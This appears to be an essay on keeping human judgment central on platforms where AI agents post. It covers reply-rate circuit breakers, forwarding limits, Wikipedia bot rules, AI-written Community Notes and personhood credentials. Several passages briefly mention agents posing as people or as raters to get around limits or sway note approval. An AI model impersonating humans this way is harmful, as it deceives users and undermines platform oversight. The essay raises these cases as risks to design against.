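| Measured quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 since the last close | Agent replies that each agent post directly draws (the branching ratio, *n*), and agent posts in a row without a person |
| Threshold | 7% | *n* above 0.8 over an hour, or 12 posts in a row |
| What it limits | All trading in shares | Agents' replies to other agents |
| Who decides | Nobody, because it is automatic | It starts automatically, and a moderator can end or extend it |
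| How activity resumes | An auction after at least 15 minutes | In steps, once *n* has stayed below 0.5 for 30 minutes |

The gap between 0.8 and 0.5 stops the rule from switching on and off every few minutes. Measuring *n* is easier on a forum than in a market, because the reply button records which post each reply answers. But an agent can also react by starting a new thread, and then the forum's operators have to infer the connection from timing, which is as unreliable as it is for price changes.

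It matters whether the forum delays replies or blocks them. Suppose *n* is 0.9 and agents normally reply after one minute. Counting the original, one outside post leads to:

| Rule | Posts within an hour | Posts in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 |
| Every reply takes ten minutes | 5.2 | 10 |
| Half of all replies blocked | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A delay gives moderators time to check the claim, but the agents eventually write just as much. Blocking half the replies cuts the total by 82%, because each blocked reply would have drawn others.

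Neither version catches errors that agents share. If a thousand agents running on one model all post the same false claim without reading one another's posts, *n* is zero. Comments on Moltbook received so few replies that the first threshold would probably never have been reached there, although agents wrote nearly everything.

### When the burst is a real emergency

Suppose a resident posts that her tap water smells of petrol. Her neighbours' agents ask which street she lives on, check the water company's website and pass warnings to one another. Within minutes *n* reaches 0.9 and the forum starts blocking their replies. An invented story about poisoned water would have produced the same burst, so the rule would block useful warnings and false ones alike.

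The damage depends on whom the forum slows down. Suppose agents write 900 replies an hour and people write 100. If the forum blocks half of everyone's replies, people still write 10% of what remains. If it blocks half of only the agents' replies, the human share rises to 18%, and if it blocks nine-tenths of them, the share rises to 53%. Limiting only the agents lets the woman and her neighbours keep reporting what they smell and gives the moderator less to read.

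However, some people depend on agents to post for them, for example because they are blind or don't speak the local language. Limiting only agents also requires the forum to know which accounts are agents, and gives agents a reason to pose as people. Slowing everyone avoids both problems but creates a worse one, because a few dozen agents arguing with one another could silence the whole forum. For a short pause, slowing only agents seems the better default, with an exception for a resident's own report that an agent has only translated or typed.

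Whoever sets the threshold also gains power over what people can discuss. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook used "break glass" measures that made it harder to share political content or join political groups. A company or government could do the same during a protest it disliked. Publishing the limits in advance, applying them to every subject and making each pause expire automatically would reduce this risk. Agents could stay just below a published limit, but this is less of a problem than in a market. At *n* = 0.79, an outside post leads to fewer than five posts instead of ten, so the limit would still have most of its intended effect.

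### Forwarding limits and sharing prompts

The best-documented limits on real platforms apply to people. After a six-month test, WhatsApp announced in January 2019 that all users could forward a message to only five chats at once, according to the company's *More changes to forwarding* (2018, later updated). WhatsApp reported that its early limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April 2020, it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. The number of such messages fell by 70% within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

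Both figures measure volume. WhatsApp can't read the messages because they are encrypted, and it acknowledged that people also forward helpful information. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the limits using data from about 6,500 public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limits slowed messages by a factor of ten or more, but a sufficiently viral message still reached the whole network. They suggest temporarily quarantining suspect messages and accounts, which would be closer to a trading halt. In their simulation, many people had seen a message before they passed it on, so there was time to intervene.

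An experiment in Brazil, reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring falsehood. Randomly chosen WhatsApp users turned off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. Their recall of false rumours that had circulated fell by more than their recall of true news. On average, they were no better at judging which rumours were true.

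Other platforms have added friction, or design choices that make an action take more effort. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter prompted people to add a comment when they reposted a tweet. Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that total sharing fell by 20%, so the prompt slowed misleading tweets only by slowing everything. Of the additional comments, 45% were a single word, and the company withdrew the prompt in December. Twitter also used a more selective measure, a warning on tweets it had already labelled as disputed or misleading. The Independent reports that people shared those tweets with a comment an estimated 29% less often, partly because of the warning.

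Reminding people about accuracy also seems to affect false claims more than true ones. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, combined 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines by 10% and had no clear effect on true ones. The experiments measured intentions in a survey, so the effect on actual sharing could differ.

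Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, offer an explanation for the pattern. In their simulation, blocking some reposts at random reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. When everyone who was blocked also learned to choose posts by quality, blocking a tenth of attempts improved quality by more than a third, and blocking more brought no further gain. Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, also used an obstacle to teach its users, by making anyone who reported a suspicious person describe the person's behaviour and clothing as well as race. Garland and colleagues report that racial profiling fell by 75%, but that the number of abandoned reports rose by 50%.

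Friction of this kind may backfire on a platform with many agents, because an agent can answer a quiz or write a comment in a moment at almost no cost. If people and agents each write 500 posts in total, and a new prompt puts off a fifth of the people and none of the agents, the human share of posts drops from 50% to 44%. A cap on posts per account avoids this, as long as an agent's owner can't open more accounts.

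### Wikipedia's rules for bots and disputed pages

Wikipedia has long required bots to get permission. On the English edition, an operator describes the bot's task, a group of experienced volunteers reviews it, and the bot usually completes a supervised trial before it gets approval. The bot edits from a separate account, and administrators can block it if it malfunctions.

The approved bots have helped remove damage. ClueBot NG, which reverses vandalism, broke down four times in 2011. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that bad edits took almost twice as long to reverse during those outages, though people eventually caught up. This shows that a well-run bot can reduce bad content, but it doesn't test the approval process, because there was no comparable Wikipedia without that process.

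Approved bots can also interfere with one another. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017) found that each bot on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over ten years. Geiger and Halfaker later examined such cases and concluded that most were routine maintenance, such as updating a link that another bot had created. The illustrative forum rule could similarly misclassify useful exchanges between agents as a runaway argument.

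Wikipedia's equivalent of a halt is temporary page protection. Under its mildest common form, only accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits can change the page. Everyone can still read it, and newcomers can usually propose changes on its discussion page. Information can therefore keep arriving while the version most readers see stays stable, which a simple stop on replies doesn't allow. Protection reduces edits from newcomers almost by definition, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor (2023) compared who edited 108 protected articles and similar unprotected ones, and how much, but didn't measure the articles' accuracy.

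### Notes that AI writes and people judge

Other designs try to reserve a decision for people, no matter how much of the content comes from AI. The largest example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes.

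The rating rule treats each rating as a sum:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is the part of the rating that comes from the rater's viewpoint matching the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which must pass a threshold. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from past ratings, and they mostly match the political left and right.

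Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note gets approval from 76 people on the left and five on the right, and the second from 60 on the left and 15 on the right. A simple count favours the first note, 81 to 75. But the first has the approval of 95% of one side and 25% of the other, which averages 60%, while the second has 75% of both. The rule therefore favours the second note. (This ignores differences in generosity and the algorithm's practice of lowering the scores of notes with few ratings.)

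In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, describe how X limits AI writers of Community Notes. A new program must first pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters accept minus the number they reject, divided by all its notes with enough ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers' notes average about 1.4% on this measure. X shows raters which notes are AI-written.

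AI's share of notes grew quickly. In an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. The publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own program, Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself, according to Miller and colleagues. The number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026.

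Raters seem to like AI notes, though the size of the difference from human notes is uncertain. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers could write only on posts that users had already questioned. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes. This human rate was twice the one R Street found, which suggests that much of R Street's gap came from the choice of posts.

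The AI notes in that experiment also tended to arrive later and so got fewer ratings. But they did better than human notes on individual ratings, with politically central raters scoring them about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. In the paper's main model, this advantage disappears among raters well to the right, at about 0.55 on a viewpoint scale where 0 is the centre.

These studies measure approval, not accuracy, so a false note that both sides believed would pass. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and other work in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. This evidence of an effect on misleading posts is better than any available for forwarding limits, but it predates AI writers.

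Raters can still reject any AI note, and their past ratings also train Community Writer and determine which of its notes it deletes, so they have a lot of influence as this text defines it. But they can choose only among proposed notes. On 42% of posts with a visible note, only AI had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues think people saw no need to add their own, though Community Writer may just have proposed a note first, as it did on 60% of the posts where it and another writer each had a note that was not deleted.

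Indicator objects that a few hobbyists and researchers now hold power that was supposed to belong to a community. X replies that anyone can build an AI writer, that the code and data are public, and that people make the final decision. This is a good answer only if the raters judge independently. A note can appear after about ten ratings, so a small number of agents posing as raters could affect whether it does. Human raters could also weaken the check by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a note is right when a version of Grok wrote it.

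Raters' attention is scarce, and most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. R Street calculated that raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that appeared and 908 for every human one, so good AI writers could save raters time. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the 2025 proposal behind this design, also suggested letting raters explain their objections so that an AI could revise the note.

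X introduced a version of that idea in February 2026, and it has done poorly so far. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. People's suggestions improved the notes, but the typical collaborative note attracted only five raters, each new version had to collect ratings again, and most of the original raters didn't return. The posts may also have been harder to write notes for, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note. An AI filters people's suggestions before other people can rate them, and it accepted 38% of those that criticised a source and 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

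### Asking or admitting only people

To find out what people think, a platform can ask a random sample of them. In an open poll, someone who wants to cast 50 false votes needs 50 accounts. If the platform instead invites 1,000 of its million accounts at random, that person needs about 53,000 accounts to expect 50 invitations. With 1,000 honest answers, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

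Most people decline to take part in surveys. By 2018 the Pew Research Center was getting answers from only about 6% of the US telephone numbers it tried. Those who do take part may paste in a chatbot's answer, as some online survey respondents already do. Paying people properly and interviewing them in person or on video helps with both problems. This is too expensive to do for every question, but the platform could afford it for a few important ones and use the results to check its cheaper measures of opinion.

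Forums can also ban agents altogether, but such bans are hard to enforce. From late 2024, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community that bans undisclosed AI. They reported that no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Stricter policing has drawbacks too. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers in December 2022. In 2023 its owner argued that moderators were punishing innocent users and restricted them from removing posts on suspicion alone. Many moderators went on strike in response.

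A human-only forum can be useful even if its ban on agents is imperfect. In the kettle example, owners' reviews still account for 90% of the final rating if they carry nine times as much weight as the agents' shared bias. The ban fails more seriously if the forum's members get their opinions from AI elsewhere, much as errors can pass between separate trading venues when traders in one watch prices in the other.

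Proof of personhood would make a ban easier to enforce. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted issuer gives each person one digital credential. The person's device uses it to create a different pseudonym for every website. A site can tell if somebody tries to open a second account, but it doesn't learn who they are, and two sites can't work out which users they share.

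The cryptography protects people only after they have proved to the issuer that they are real, and this step is controversial. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, verifies people by scanning their irises. In 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data, and in 2025 a court in Kenya ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. Using official documents instead would exclude the roughly 800 million people who have none. Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, so that nobody depends on one company or government. But a person could then get a credential from each issuer and open several accounts, which weakens the limit on accounts per person.

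A credential also shows only that an account belongs to a person. Its owner can let an agent write every post, or rent the account to somebody else. The limit on numbers still helps, because someone who wants a thousand false accounts has to find a thousand people willing to lend their credentials, and some of them may reveal the scheme.

### Saying whom an agent represents

If a platform allows agents to take part, a label can show whom they act for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The owner's identity provider would issue a signed token that identifies the agent and its owner and lists what the agent may do. A website could check the token before accepting a post.

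Labels that identify each agent's owner would let a forum count owners instead of accounts. Moltbook, where one person could register dozens of agents, could have used them to give each owner one vote. If the label also named the underlying model, the forum could check whether a thousand similar reviews came from one model or many. That still can't be determined from European trading records.

Naming owners publicly would endanger some of them, such as an employee whose agent reports a company's misconduct. The forum could check the owner's identity privately and display only a pseudonym or a general description, such as "acts for a kettle manufacturer". Dishonest operators will leave the label off, and if readers distrust labelled agents, honest operators will be tempted to do the same. Operators therefore need a reward for labelling their agents. X gives AI writers larger quotas when raters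 approve of their notes, and a forum could similarly let labelled agents post more than unidentified accounts.

Chiodo and Müller go further in their proposals for governing interacting agents. They suggest a register of automated systems, introduced in phases, along with licences for developers and operators and requirements to monitor what the systems do. They give the example of electricity companies that each program their customers' appliances to switch on when demand is lowest. If the companies all choose 2 a.m., the surge could overload the grid, even though every program works as intended. A register might let somebody notice the clash beforehand. Licensing could also reduce the number of systems, and so the number of possible clashes.

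But a register that included every simple script would be enormous, and the licensing authority could keep out critics or small competitors. Platforms can keep smaller registers by requiring registration for automated posting, as Wikipedia already does for bots and X does for AI note writers. However, no platform can see how its agents behave elsewhere, so these registers wouldn't catch a problem that develops across several sites.

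*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds rollbacks, tools for undoing what an agent has done. Exchanges did something similar after the Flash Crash, when they cancelled the most extreme trades. The spread of false information is harder to undo, because deleting 10,000 false posts doesn't make anyone forget them. A platform would need to record which accounts had seen the posts so it could send them a correction, and that record would threaten privacy.
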